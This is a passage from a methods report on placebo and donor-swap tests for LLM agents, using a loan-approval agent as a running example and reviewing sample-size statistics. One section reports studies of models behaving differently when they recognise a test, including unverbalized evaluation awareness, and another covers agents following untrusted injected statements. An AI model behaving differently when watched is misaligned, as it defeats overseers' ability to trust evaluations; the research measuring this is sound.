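3. Restore the environment before each branch starts. If the agent emailed the applicant in one branch, the email must not exist in the others. In the placebo branch, later queries about the salary must also return the donor's figure. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, did this when they falsified a calculator's results, storing each false answer so that a repeated calculation gave the same one.

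4. Run each branch to the end several times and compare the approval rates.

The tester should compare the placebo branches with fresh runs on the real statement, not with the original run. Redrawing one step of a run also redraws every random step after it, so an early, irrelevant step can appear to matter (Shah 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). The first step in Mahale's chain influences nothing, but measured against the original run, it appears to have exactly the same effect as the decisive retrieval. When everything after that first step is re-run, the average outcome is 0.5 whether the step keeps its original value or is redrawn, so its measured effect is zero. For the retrieval, the average is 0.95 when its value is kept at 1 and 0.5 when it is redrawn. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses this kind of baseline, with at least three new runs of the agent's original action.

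A saved state can omit information that affects how the run continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies behaved differently from the uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed this, because copies of the same state always agreed. The saved files were identical, but they did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed every discrepancy.

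These differences never changed the final grade, and the experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such faults would distort a placebo test. A tester who compares approval rates needs the probability of each decision to stay the same across runs, but the runs don't have to be identical.

The closest working example is *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark in which one model tries to correct another's mistakes. It simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds and adjust stock. To restore a failed run, the software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. It then substitutes one corrected action and lets the original agent finish the task five times. The score is the success rate of those runs minus that of five runs that repeat the agent's own action.

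Canale and Soulis's "paired placebo" is a null re-run, because it repeats the action without replacing anything. They also used these re-runs to select cases, keeping only failed runs that succeeded on at most 20% of re-runs. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. This increase measures how well the model can repair a run, but a repair can work without addressing the original cause of the failure.

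### Re-running whole episodes

A tester who cannot save the agent's state can repeat the entire task. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated robot arm. When the arm stalled, a small neural network took over for 40 steps, then returned control to the robot's usual controller. They ran 324 starting scenes for each of four tasks, three times with the correction and three times without.

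When the researchers ran each random seed three times without correction, some runs succeeded and others failed on 39–60% of seeds, depending on the task. The seed fixed the scene but not the controller's random choices. When the researchers fixed those choices too, repeated runs agreed on all 100 seeds they checked.

In a task where the agent had to hit a block with a hammer, 63.5% of failed episodes succeeded when re-run with the correction. But 43.2% also succeeded on a plain re-run, so the correction accounts for only about 20 percentage points. Among episodes that had succeeded, 29.1% failed with the correction and 36.8% failed on a plain re-run. In another task, 40.7% of failed episodes succeeded with the correction, compared with 43.3% on a plain re-run.

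Subtracting the re-run rates changes the explanation of the gain but not its size. If b is the success rate without the correction, r the share of failures it rescues and h the share of successes it spoils, then

net effect = r(1 − b) − hb.

For the hammer task, b is 54.0%, so the net effect is 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54, or 13.5 percentage points. The net effect for the plain re-runs is zero, because their rescues and failures balance. The correction matters when a tester selects cases by their first outcome. For example, the random lending agent would approve 30% of the applicants it had just refused, whatever new statement the tester supplied.

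Sheng and colleagues also call their re-run a placebo, although it is another null re-run. Two of their other conditions, pausing the arm and making it perform a fixed movement that ignored the scene, are closer to a sham treatment. Neither changed the success rate by as much as two points, so merely interrupting the controller doesn't seem to explain the gain. Moving the arm back to an earlier position worked about as well as the trained network, although the results did not consistently meet the researchers' standard for equivalence.

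Their results also show a risk in running the arms on different days. Over eleven rounds with identical code and scenes, the uncorrected success rate varied by 14.5 points, whereas chance alone should have produced a range of about 9.

### Replacing every search result

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues changed what an agent's tools returned but kept the prompt, tools, eight-step limit and model settings the same. The agents answered questions that require facts from two pages. The table gives their F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

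| What each search returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct search results | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Paragraphs from the wrong pages | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Comparing the last two rows is a placebo test, although the researchers describe this as a study of corrupted feedback. Irrelevant paragraphs did far more harm than an absence of evidence, which should not happen if agents respond only to useful content. The placebo is imperfect because the paragraphs came from a collection assembled for the same question and could have contained misleading clues.

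The agents may also have failed by not answering. With the wrong paragraphs, GPT-4o averaged 7.81 of its eight steps, so it may often have run out of steps before answering. On a fact-checking task, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67.1% without evidence to 11.0% with the wrong paragraphs, which is worse than guessing. Irrelevant text is unlikely to cause wrong verdicts that consistently, but missing answers would explain the score. A tester should therefore count wrong decisions and unfinished runs separately.

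A single bad result did much less damage when good ones followed. When only the first search returned a wrong but related page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1. So swapping one result can have little total effect even on an agent that relies heavily on its tools. To find out whether the agent depends on the bank's database at all, the tester has to replace every response from it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) runs both kinds of test on agents that zoom in on parts of an image, replacing either one view or all of them.

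### Do agents act on their own verdicts?

The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* recognised almost all sham search results as useless. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether that judgement determined the next action. After each result, they copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the run.

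On 300 new questions, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters almost never answered after judging five results in a row useless. They answered 3 of the 125, 2 of the 283 and 0 of the 289 questions that reached that point. In an earlier set of questions, answering at that point would have been correct 15–17% of the time, while continuing led to a correct answer at most 7% of the time.

Searching again is a sensible response to a useless result, so the low rates alone don't show that the agents disregarded their verdicts. The researchers therefore compared runs at the same step, some in which the agent had judged every result useless and others in which it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that gives up on a failing source should answer more often in the first group, but all three models answered less often, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Part of that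 gap is reasonable, because an agent with some useful evidence has more reason to answer.

The models did respond to a deadline. They usually answered on the last action allowed, whether the prompt stated a limit of eight or sixteen. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose stopping partly followed the evidence.

This study uses placebo evidence in a related intervention, not in a placebo test of dependence. The researchers controlled when searches failed but not which verdicts the agents reached, so runs with different verdicts may differ in other ways. For the lender, the study is mainly useful as a warning about rationales, because an agent that writes "this statement is unreadable" may go on as if it had written nothing.

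### Changing only the source

The source of a document can matter as much as its content. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, added a statement to an agent's task and changed only its source label, from trusted and current to untrusted and external. They recorded which tool the agent chose and the arguments, or values, it passed. In one of the 450 tasks, the correct tool exchanged an item for a customer. The added statement either supported the exchange or told the agent to cancel the order.

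Across five models, changing the label altered 1.7% of choices when the statement supported the correct action and 5.4% when it competed with it. The label should make no difference when the statement is supporting, so changing it is an inert edit and the 1.7% is a useful baseline. An agent should pay attention to the label when the statement is competing, so that part of the study tests a counterfactual edit to the source and is not a placebo test.

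An average rate of 5.4% could mean that the models ignored competing statements or that they followed them, regardless of source. The error rates suggest that they mostly ignored them. The models chose wrongly 6.7% of the time without the added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2% with a trusted one, so they discounted the untrusted source, but not completely. The label's effect varied widely across models, from 0.8% of choices changed to 15.0%.

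Each task involved a single choice, and the source was given only as a line of text in the prompt, so the results don't show whether an agent keeps track of which tool supplied a document several steps earlier. The lender's tester could check this by branching the run before the bank statement arrives, then delivering the same page from the bank's own database in one branch and as a file uploaded by the applicant in the other. An agent that considers the source should check the uploaded statement more often, or refer more of those cases to a person.

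## When does a placebo test give the wrong answer?

A donor swap can produce a false alarm, where the tester concludes that the agent ignored evidence that did affect its decision. It can also produce false reassurance, where the tester concludes that the decision depended on evidence that had no effect. In econometrics, a study passes a placebo test when the test finds no effect, so a weak test tends to give false reassurance. In a donor swap, finding no effect counts against the agent, so a weak swap tends to raise false alarms. A swap that changes more than the salary tends to give false reassurance.

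To avoid both errors, the placebo must carry no information about the case but otherwise resemble the real input. The agent must also be able to respond, and the score must cover the decisions the tester's claim is about.

### Faulty placebos

A placebo most easily retains information when its donor is too similar to the original. The applicant's own statement from last month would fit the file but show the same £3,200 salary, so a careful agent would approve the loan again and the tester would record a false alarm. Market data from a slightly earlier date carry a similar risk, because a 50-day average price changes slowly. The tester can check for this by applying the lending policy to the placebo files. If the correct decision is usually the same as for the real files, the donors are too similar, and the tester should draw them from the other side of the threshold.

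Cases that are supposed to be unpredictable can contain information, and the forecasts in Aggarwal's weather panels may have. The models committed to an answer 9.1% of the time with no data and 55.7% with a full panel, the largest increase among the three subjects added after the original study. The panels were not placebos if their forecasts were more accurate than always giving the average chance of rain. Checking this requires a record of whether it rained, which Aggarwal did not have.

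A placebo that visibly doesn't belong in the file causes the opposite error. If the postcode agent also checked that the names on all the documents match, it would refuse a file containing a stranger's statement, whatever the salary, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the agent had read the salary. Without the later swaps, Aggarwal's panel for the wrong asset could have misled in the same way.

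To detect this problem, the tester can add a donor statement that shows the same salary as the applicant's. If that changes more decisions than a re-run does, something other than the salary is responsible. The tester can then edit the donor statement until the extra changes disappear.

A placebo can also differ so much from the real input that it removes other features that affect the agent's decision. If an agent approves any file with a bank's logo and a column of figures, replacing the statement with a blank page will make it refuse. The tester would again wrongly conclude that the agent reads the salary. A donor statement keeps the logo and the figures, so the agent would still approve, which would show that it doesn't read the salary. If the tester doesn't know which features matter, a series of placebos that each keep a little more of the statement's appearance can help to find them.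 Staying close to the original also leaves researchers fewer choices to adjust until they get the result they want, as Eggers and colleagues point out.

Control cases need the same care. In each of Aggarwal's three added subjects, the word "will" appeared in every unanswerable question and no answerable one, so a model could have told them apart by that word alone. The later questions about alarms and covered dice removed this shortcut.

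### Saturated agents, averages and unreadable output

A saturated agent can cause either error. A tester looking for dependence may wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the statement, when it would use it in a closer case. A tester looking for a presentation effect may wrongly conclude that there is none. The positive control detects saturation, and using cases nearer the threshold sometimes removes it.

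Saturated agents also distort averages. Five of Aggarwal's 12 models never varied in whether they committed, so each contributed a difference of exactly zero between real and fabricated panels. These zeros made the average difference look small and precise, which helped it pass the equivalence test. Among the seven models that did vary, replacing the indicators raised commitment by 1.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −3.6 to 5.4. That interval extends past the test's 5-point margin, so the result no longer passes. With five zeros in the average, a 5-point margin for all 12 models allows an average difference of 8.6 points among the other seven.

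The average effect can also be near zero because agents respond in opposite directions, as the cautious and aggressive trading agents did when given reminders. If a donor statement raises one agent's approval rate by 20 points and lowers another's by 20, the pooled rate stays the same. The excess flip rate is 4% for each agent, so the two effects don't cancel. The tester should calculate this rate for each agent and case before averaging, and report the agents separately.

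A placebo test can also give the wrong answer when the agent's output is unreadable, because the recorded decision may not be the agent's own. Suppose badly formatted donor statements cause 20% of the postcode agent's runs to end in output that the software can't read. If the software counts those runs as refusals, the approval rate falls from 96% to 77%, and the agent appears to depend on the statement. If unreadable output is common with both the original and donor statements, it can hide a real difference, so that the agent wrongly appears not to depend on the statement. Counting unreadable runs separately in each arm reveals the problem. The tester can then fix the format or the software, and report the result with those runs included and excluded. In Aggarwal's experiment, one model's output was mostly unreadable. Excluding that model hardly changed the difference between real and fabricated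 panels, which was then 0.8 points.

### Prior knowledge and recognised tests

A donor swap works only if the tester controls every source of the fact being tested, but the model may have learned that fact in training. If a tester uses the published accounts of a famous company, the agent may remember the real figures and keep its decision when the accounts change. The finding of no dependence is correct for that company, but it is a false alarm for the private applicants the agent will assess in use, because the agent can learn their finances only from their files.

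Running the agent without the document can reveal whether it already knows the facts. The simplest fix is to use private or invented facts. Recent events also work if the tester controls the agent's search results.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' ability to recognise tests, recognition can bias results either way. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

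Those links are only correlations, but *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes an experiment in which researchers located activity associated with test awareness inside several models, then strengthened or weakened it while the models worked on safety-related tasks. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a summary of the same research, reports that this awareness significantly affected safety behaviour and that the effect differed between models.

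An agent might recognise a placebo test in every arm and read all the statements more carefully than usual. The test would then find dependence that is missing from the lender's live decisions, giving false reassurance. To reduce this risk, the tester can use copies of genuine applications with the agent's normal instructions, and compare its approval rate with the rate on similar live files. If only the edited statements look artificial, a changed decision may be a response to the editing itself. The tester can check for this by passing the applicant's own statement through the same editing software with the salary unchanged.

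Searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests is a weaker check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open-weight models in the study distinguished tests from ordinary use in their internal activity, and a model need not write this distinction down. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program expects, more often in test-like settings. They then resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. It still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in the test-like settings. In a smaller replication with another model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. The experiment shows that the behaviour can continue without any detectable mention of a test, but it doesn't show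 how often this happens in ordinary agents, because the researchers had trained these models to behave this way.

Another option is to drop the runs in which the agent mentions a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) did this in a study of how 15 models respond to cues in a user's message or in a tool's output. A judge flagged 2.7% of the runs with user cues and 0.9% of those with tool cues, and removing them barely changed the comparison. According to the paper, the judge may have made mistakes, and dropping runs can bias the results.

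### Scoring only some of the cases

Dropping cases changes the population that the test measures. Testers often score only the cases that the agent originally got right, because edits to cases it misjudged are hard to interpret. But the agent may respond to edits more often in the scored cases than in the dropped ones.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the difference this makes. Let A be 1 if the agent responds appropriately to the edit and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The response rate is E[A] across all cases and E[AC]/E[C] across the correct ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives

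gap = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if correct answers and appropriate responses tend to occur together. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the agent works.

The table applies it to an invented lending test with 100 files and to Pan and Pan's largest experiment, which gave the model GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems. The experimenters overwrote an intermediate value in each problem, and a program calculated the new answer. The model saw the original and edited problems separately.

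| | Invented lending test | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first, responds to the edit | 45 | 299 |
| Correct at first, doesn't respond | 15 | 216 |
| Wrong at first, responds to the edit | 15 | 208 |
| Wrong at first, doesn't respond | 25 | 277 |
| Response rate, all cases | 60.0% | 50.7% |
| Response rate, correct cases only | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Gap | 15.0 points | 7.4 points |

In the lending test, the covariance is 0.45 − 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.09. Dividing it by 0.60, the share of cases that were correct, gives an overestimate of 0.15. A tester who scored only the correct cases would report that the agent responds to 75% of edits, when it responds to 60%.

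The gap also equals the share of cases excluded multiplied by the difference in response rates between the included and excluded cases. In the lending test, this is 0.40 × (75% − 37.5%) = 15 points. The gap therefore can't exceed the share excluded. Dropping 2.7% of runs because they mention a test can move a rate by at most 2.7 points, while dropping half the runs could move it by as much as 50 points.

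For GLM-5.3, part of the gap comes from problem difficulty. When a problem had only one operation that the experimenters could edit, the model got 75% of the original problems right and responded appropriately to 92% of the edits. When a problem had eight, the figures were 36% and 42%. Keeping only correct answers therefore favours easy problems, on which the model also handles edits better. Differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of the gap, and Pan and Pan do not explain the rest. Three other models had gaps of 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, though the two smaller gaps could be due to chance. Leaving out unreadable answers, instead of counting them as failures to respond, reduced each of the four gaps by less than a point.

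The response rates are harder to interpret than the gap. Pan and Pan count a response as appropriate only if the model solves the edited problem, so a model that notices the new value and then makes an arithmetic mistake counts as not responding. GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of the original problems and 50.7% of the edited ones, as one would expect if the second figure mostly measured arithmetic skill. This problem should matter less for the lending agent, which has to compare the salary with a threshold.

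Selection can also raise false alarms. If an agent remembers some cases from training, it will tend to get those right and to ignore edits to them, so the covariance may be negative. Pan and Pan construct a theoretical example in which selection reverses the ranking of two models. One responds to 45% of edits and the other to 70%, but among correct answers the rates are 50.4% and 30.8%. They detected no such shortcuts in their main experiment.

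In a review of 18 papers, Pan and Pan also found analyses that filtered cases by something other than correctness. Some kept only cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer, and others kept only cases in which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. The formula applies to any of these filters if C means that a case is included in the score.

It also applies when the tester scores only the cases in which the agent cited the bank statement. That restriction is right if the claim is that the agent's decisions depend on the statement when it cites it, but the result should not be presented as the agent's dependence on statements in general. The tester should also select cases by the citation in the original run alone, because a swap can change what the agent cites. Suppose the agent approves the loan and cites the statement in 100 files. After a donor swap,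 it refuses 80 of them, but in 50 of those refusals it cites only the lending policy. A tester who required the agent to cite the statement in both runs would keep only 50 files, 30 of them refusals, and would report that 60% of decisions changed instead of 80%.

The best fix is to score every case. The lender can do this because its policy gives the correct decision for every edited file. A tester who can't score every case should state which cases the score covers and, where possible, also report the rate for all cases. Any re-run rate the tester subtracts must come from the same cases as the score.

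### Simulated people who change with the prompt

Many agents talk to their users, and testers often have a language model play the user. Suppose the lending agent interviews applicants, and the tester lowers the salary in the simulated applicant's instructions as well as on the statement. The model may then play the applicant differently, mentioning debts or sounding less sure of keeping the job. If the agent refuses the loan because of those answers, the tester will wrongly conclude that the statement caused the refusal.

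Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. In a real experiment, the treatment can't change a person's background, because that was settled beforehand. But a language model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open using all the text so far, including the treatment. In the data it learned from, different kinds of people receive different treatments, so changing the treatment can also change the kind of person the model assumes. An experiment on the model therefore has the same weakness as the lender's past records.

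Lin and colleagues detected drift with negative-control outcomes, which here are traits that the treatment should not affect. In one experiment, most of the models played 100 people, each described only by age and sex. Each simulated person read a statement either for or against making border security a priority, then said how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be for the government. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers asked about the person's race, citizenship, party, ideology and views on other issues. Reading a statement about the border can't change anyone's race, so if the answers about race differ between the two versions, the model is playing different people.

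To measure the drift, they compared the distributions of answers. If Z is the trait and T is the version of the prompt,

distance = ½ Σ |P(Z = z | T = 1) − P(Z = z | T = 0)|

where the sum covers every possible answer z. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no answers in common. They found substantial distances for most models, both in this survey and in conversations with an agent that either praised or criticised a book or film.

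Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some distance would appear even without drift. If a simulated person answers a yes-or-no question at random, two sets of 30 answers will differ by about 0.10 on average. For Gemini 3 Flash they used sets of only five, which would differ by about 0.25. Running the same version twice would provide a baseline, as a null re-run does for decisions.

The result also depends on which trait is tested. Race and citizenship are safe to test because the treatment can't affect them, but they may stay the same even when other traits change. In the book experiment, they barely changed for some models, although the measured effect of the agent's bias kept shifting as the researchers specified more about the person. Asking whether the person had heard of the book was more sensitive, but a real reader might answer that question differently after different conversations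 about the book, so a change is weaker evidence of drift. One model often refused to answer, and if most answers in both versions are refusals, the distributions will look alike whatever else has changed.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues propose writing more traits into the prompt. They asked the simulated people about two traits at a time, picked one set of answers at random from the two versions, and gave it to both. In the survey, drift eventually fell, but for several models it first rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. Questions closely related to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that often employs immigrants, helped more. In the conversations, the method worked for many models but hardly at all for others.

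Specifying a trait doesn't always hold it constant, either. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports that models keep a trait steadier when the prompt gives the person a definite preference than when it says the person has none. A lender's safest course is to script the applicant's replies so they are identical in every arm. If the replies have to vary, the tester can make a separate copy of each conversation, ask the simulated applicant there for their age or years at their current address, and check that the answers don't change with the salary.

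### A checklist for an agent test

The seven questions that Eggers and colleagues ask about any placebo test can be rewritten for an agent as follows.

1. What claim does the test check, and for which cases? If the score leaves out files that the agent misjudged or did not cite, the claim should leave them out too.
2. What else could explain the agent's decision? For the lending agent, the main suspects are the postcode, the presence of a statement, other evidence in the file and chance.
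3. Did the tester replace the input, the decision or the set of cases?
4. Why should the placebo carry no information about the case?
5. What does the placebo share with the real input? An agent swayed by the format, length or position of the real statement should be swayed by the placebo as well.
6. Could the placebo change decisions for reasons of its own? It might contradict another page, produce unreadable output, reveal the test or alter a simulated applicant's replies.
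7. Could the test detect the smallest dependence that would matter, and did the agent respond to the positive control?

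## How many runs does a placebo test need?

A tester can detect strong dependence in a single case with very few runs. Suppose they run the statement reader five times on the original file, where it approves with probability 0.96, and five times with a donor statement showing £1,900, where it approves with probability 0.05. The most likely result is five approvals and five refusals. If the statement made no difference, every way of dividing those ten decisions into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only 2 of the 252 ways put all the approvals in one group, so the p-value is 2/252, or .008. This is a permutation test, and with this agent it would give a significant result about 93% of the time.

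Detecting weak dependence can take hundreds of runs, and showing that an agent ignores a statement usually takes more. The sample sizes below are this report's own calculations from standard approximations, except where a source is named. They assume independent runs, a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size.

### Why a non-significant difference is weak evidence

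Let a and b be the approval rates with the real and donor statements. If the tester uses different cases in the two arms and runs each case once, the number of runs needed in each arm is

n = 7.849 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The constant, 7.849, is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. To tell an approval rate of 40% from one of 50%, the tester needs 7.849 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10², or about 385 runs per arm.

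With only 100 runs per arm, the power falls to 30%, so the test would miss this 10-point effect 70% of the time. If the input had no effect, the result would be non-significant 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a non-significant result therefore multiplies the odds of no effect, relative to a 10-point effect, by only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36.

Halving the size of the effect a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of runs it needs. In an example from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), where each run is a pass through a whole benchmark, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

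### Comparing the real and placebo arms directly

A common mistake is to test each arm against the no-statement arm and then compare whether the results are significant. For example, an agent might approve 80 of 200 files with no statement, 104 of 200 with the real statements and 94 of 200 with placebo statements. The real statements raise approval by 12 points (p = .02) and the placebos by 7 (p = .16), so only the real statements have a significant effect. But the real and placebo arms differ by only 5 points (p = .32), so the results don't show that the content of the real statements matters. They are compatible with an agent that responds to any statement at all.

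Comparing the placebo estimate with zero makes sense in an econometric placebo test, because the researcher wants to know whether the method finds an effect where there is none. The claim about the agent is that a document's real content affects its decisions beyond the effect of having a document at all, so the tester has to test the difference between the real and placebo arms.

A small, uncertain placebo effect is harder to handle. *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance*, a 2026 blog post about a proposal by Miha Gazvoda, says that biomedical researchers subtract the placebo estimate from the main one, which doubles the variance of the result. Economists, it says, usually ignore a placebo estimate that isn't significant. The post recommends subtracting part of the estimate, and using repeated experiments, where they exist, to work out how much. A commenter objects that a researcher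 who uses the placebo to correct the result then needs another placebo to test the correction.

The lender's tester faces this choice with inert edits. If rewording the small print changes 9% of decisions and re-running with no edit changes 8%, the one-point difference may come from the wording or from chance. Subtracting the full point from the result of a donor swap adds sampling error, perhaps for no benefit. With many cases, the tester can fit a model to estimate how much of the difference to subtract.

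### Showing that a difference is small

To show that an agent ignores the statement, the tester needs an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference is large and requires evidence that it isn't. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) argue in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests* that researchers should treat placebo tests this way. A researcher with little data will usually pass an ordinary test but will usually fail an equivalence test.

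Large samples cause the opposite problem, as Hartman and Hidalgo show with an example from Los Angeles. Brady and McNulty studied how moving polling places affected turnout there. Their comparison required that voters whose polling places moved had previously lived about as far from their polling places as other voters did. The average distances differed by 0.034 miles, or 60 yards. The sample was so large that this trivial gap was highly statistically significant, and an ordinary test would have cast doubt on the study. Hartman and Hidalgo instead tested whether the gap was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, about 98 yards, and the study passed easily.

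The usual method is two one-sided tests. If δ is the margin, one test checks that the difference is above −δ and the other that it is below +δ. Both are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. If both approval rates are really p, the number of runs needed in each arm is

n = 8.564 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

Here the constant is (1.645 + 1.282)². The second number is larger than before because each one-sided test must pass 90% of the time for both to pass together 80% of the time. With approval rates near 37.5% and a margin of 5 points, the tester needs 8.564 × 0.469 / 0.05², or about 1,606 runs per arm.

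The number of runs needed depends heavily on the margin, which Hartman and Hidalgo say researchers should choose from knowledge of the subject. When that is impossible, they suggest a default of 0.36 standard deviations. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) adopts a version of this default for placebo tests on earlier time periods, but calls the need to specify a range in advance the method's main shortcoming. The default would be too wide for the lender. At an approval rate of 37.5%, the standard deviation of a single decision is 48 percentage points, so the margin would be 17 points. An agent could change its decision on one application in six because of the statement and still be classified as ignoring it.

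*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its margin better. It used a 5-point margin to compare eight models in the same tier, because that tier was 30 to 48 points away from a separate one. By contrast, *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a 10-point margin for success rates on 40 tasks and acknowledges that its records contain no outside reason for that figure. The set-ups it compared failed the test anyway, with estimated differences of 10.0 and 9.6 points.

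A margin can also be too wide to rule out an agent that never responds. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) discusses this problem for simulated survey respondents. A simulation that always gives the same answer has an effect of zero, so it "matches" the human effect whenever that effect is small compared with the margin. The lender's margin should therefore be well below the change a careful loan officer would show.

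Choosing the margin after seeing the results, as Aggarwal did, defeats its purpose, because a researcher can always find one wide enough to pass the test. Researchers who didn't fix a margin in advance can report the smallest one their data support. In Los Angeles it was 61 yards, and readers can judge whether that distance matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds", because they rule out larger effects without establishing that smaller ones are negligible. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for margins chosen after the fact.

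Eggers and colleagues agree that equivalence tests place the burden of proof sensibly, but reply that readers learn little from an imprecise placebo test, whichever null hypothesis it uses. For instance, with 100 runs per arm and approval rates near 37.5% in the lending example, the 90% interval extends about 11 points either side of the estimate, so it can never fit inside a 5-point margin. The agent would fail the equivalence test whether or not it read the statement. Under Hartman and Hidalgo's method, the tester could not claim that the agent ignores the statement, but would need more data to find out whether it does.

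### Using each case in both arms

Running the same cases in both arms can eliminate most of these runs, because differences between applicants cancel out. The number of pairs needed then depends on how often the two runs on a case disagree. If 10% of pairs disagree and the true approval rates are equal, the tester needs about 343 pairs (8.564 × 0.10 / 0.05²) to show equivalence within 5 percentage points.

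The reduction in pairs depends on the agent being consistent. If every file had the same 37.5% chance of approval, 46.9% of pairs would disagree by chance, and the tester would again need about 1,606 pairs.

| Aim | Assumption | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect 40% against 50% approval | Different cases in each arm | 385 runs per arm |
| Detect 40% against 50% approval | Same cases in both arms, 20% of pairs disagree | 150 pairs |
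| Show a difference under 5 points, near 37.5% approval | Different cases in each arm, no true difference | 1,606 runs per arm |
| Show a difference under 5 points, near 37.5% approval | Same cases in both arms, 10% of pairs disagree, no true difference | 343 pairs |
| Detect a 15% flip rate over a 10% re-run rate | The two kinds of flip are independent | 683 cases |

The tester can analyse the pairs with McNemar's test, which ignores pairs that agree and checks whether the rest differ more often in one direction than the other. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead reports that two conditions are equivalent within 5 points from three runs of each. The paper acknowledges that this result is only suggestive, and that McNemar's test or a permutation test on the 5,000 individual problems would have been stronger without any more calls to the model.

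A permutation test for pairs swaps the "real" and "placebo" labels within each pair and checks how often a difference at least as large as the observed one appears. The number of pairs limits how small the p-value can be. Five pairs, as in the study of trading agents by Safder and colleagues, allow only 32 arrangements, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or .0625. For unpaired groups, according to Hagemann's *Placebo Inference on Treatment Effects When the Number of Clusters Is Small* (2017), a one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least three treated and three untreated groups, which allow 20 arrangements.

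The last row of the table is for the excess flip rate, which requires 683 cases. Each case includes one comparison between the real and donor files and one between identical files. If the comparisons share no runs, each case needs four runs, for a total of 2,732. Borderline files tend to flip in both comparisons, which reduces the number of cases required. If the correlation between the two kinds of flip were 0.3, about 480 cases would be needed.

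The excess flip rate needs many runs to detect weak dependence because it equals the square of the gap in approval probability. If an agent approves every file with probability 0.9 when the statement is good and 0.7 when it is bad, its decisions differ 34% of the time under a swap and 30% of the time in re-runs, averaged over the real and donor files. Detecting that 4-point excess would take about 2,131 swap comparisons and as many re-run comparisons. Telling a 90% approval rate from a 70% one takes 59 runs per arm.

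The tester can therefore use far fewer runs by always replacing a good statement with a bad one, instead of shuffling the statements, and comparing approval rates. An agent that reads the statements should approve less often after the replacement. The flip rate is still worth reporting, in case the agent responds to different files in opposite directions and the changes cancel out in the approval rate.

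### More runs or more cases?

Running each case several times is easier than building new cases, but it adds less information than the number of runs suggests. An agent that approved an applicant once will probably do so again, so the second run reveals little about how it treats other applicants. If there are m runs per case and the correlation between runs on the same case is r, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with the same number of independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

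design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. With 100 cases and r = 0.74, running each case once is equivalent to 100 independent runs, running each five times is equivalent to 126, and running each twenty times is equivalent to 133. More repeats can't raise the equivalent number above 100/0.74, or about 135.

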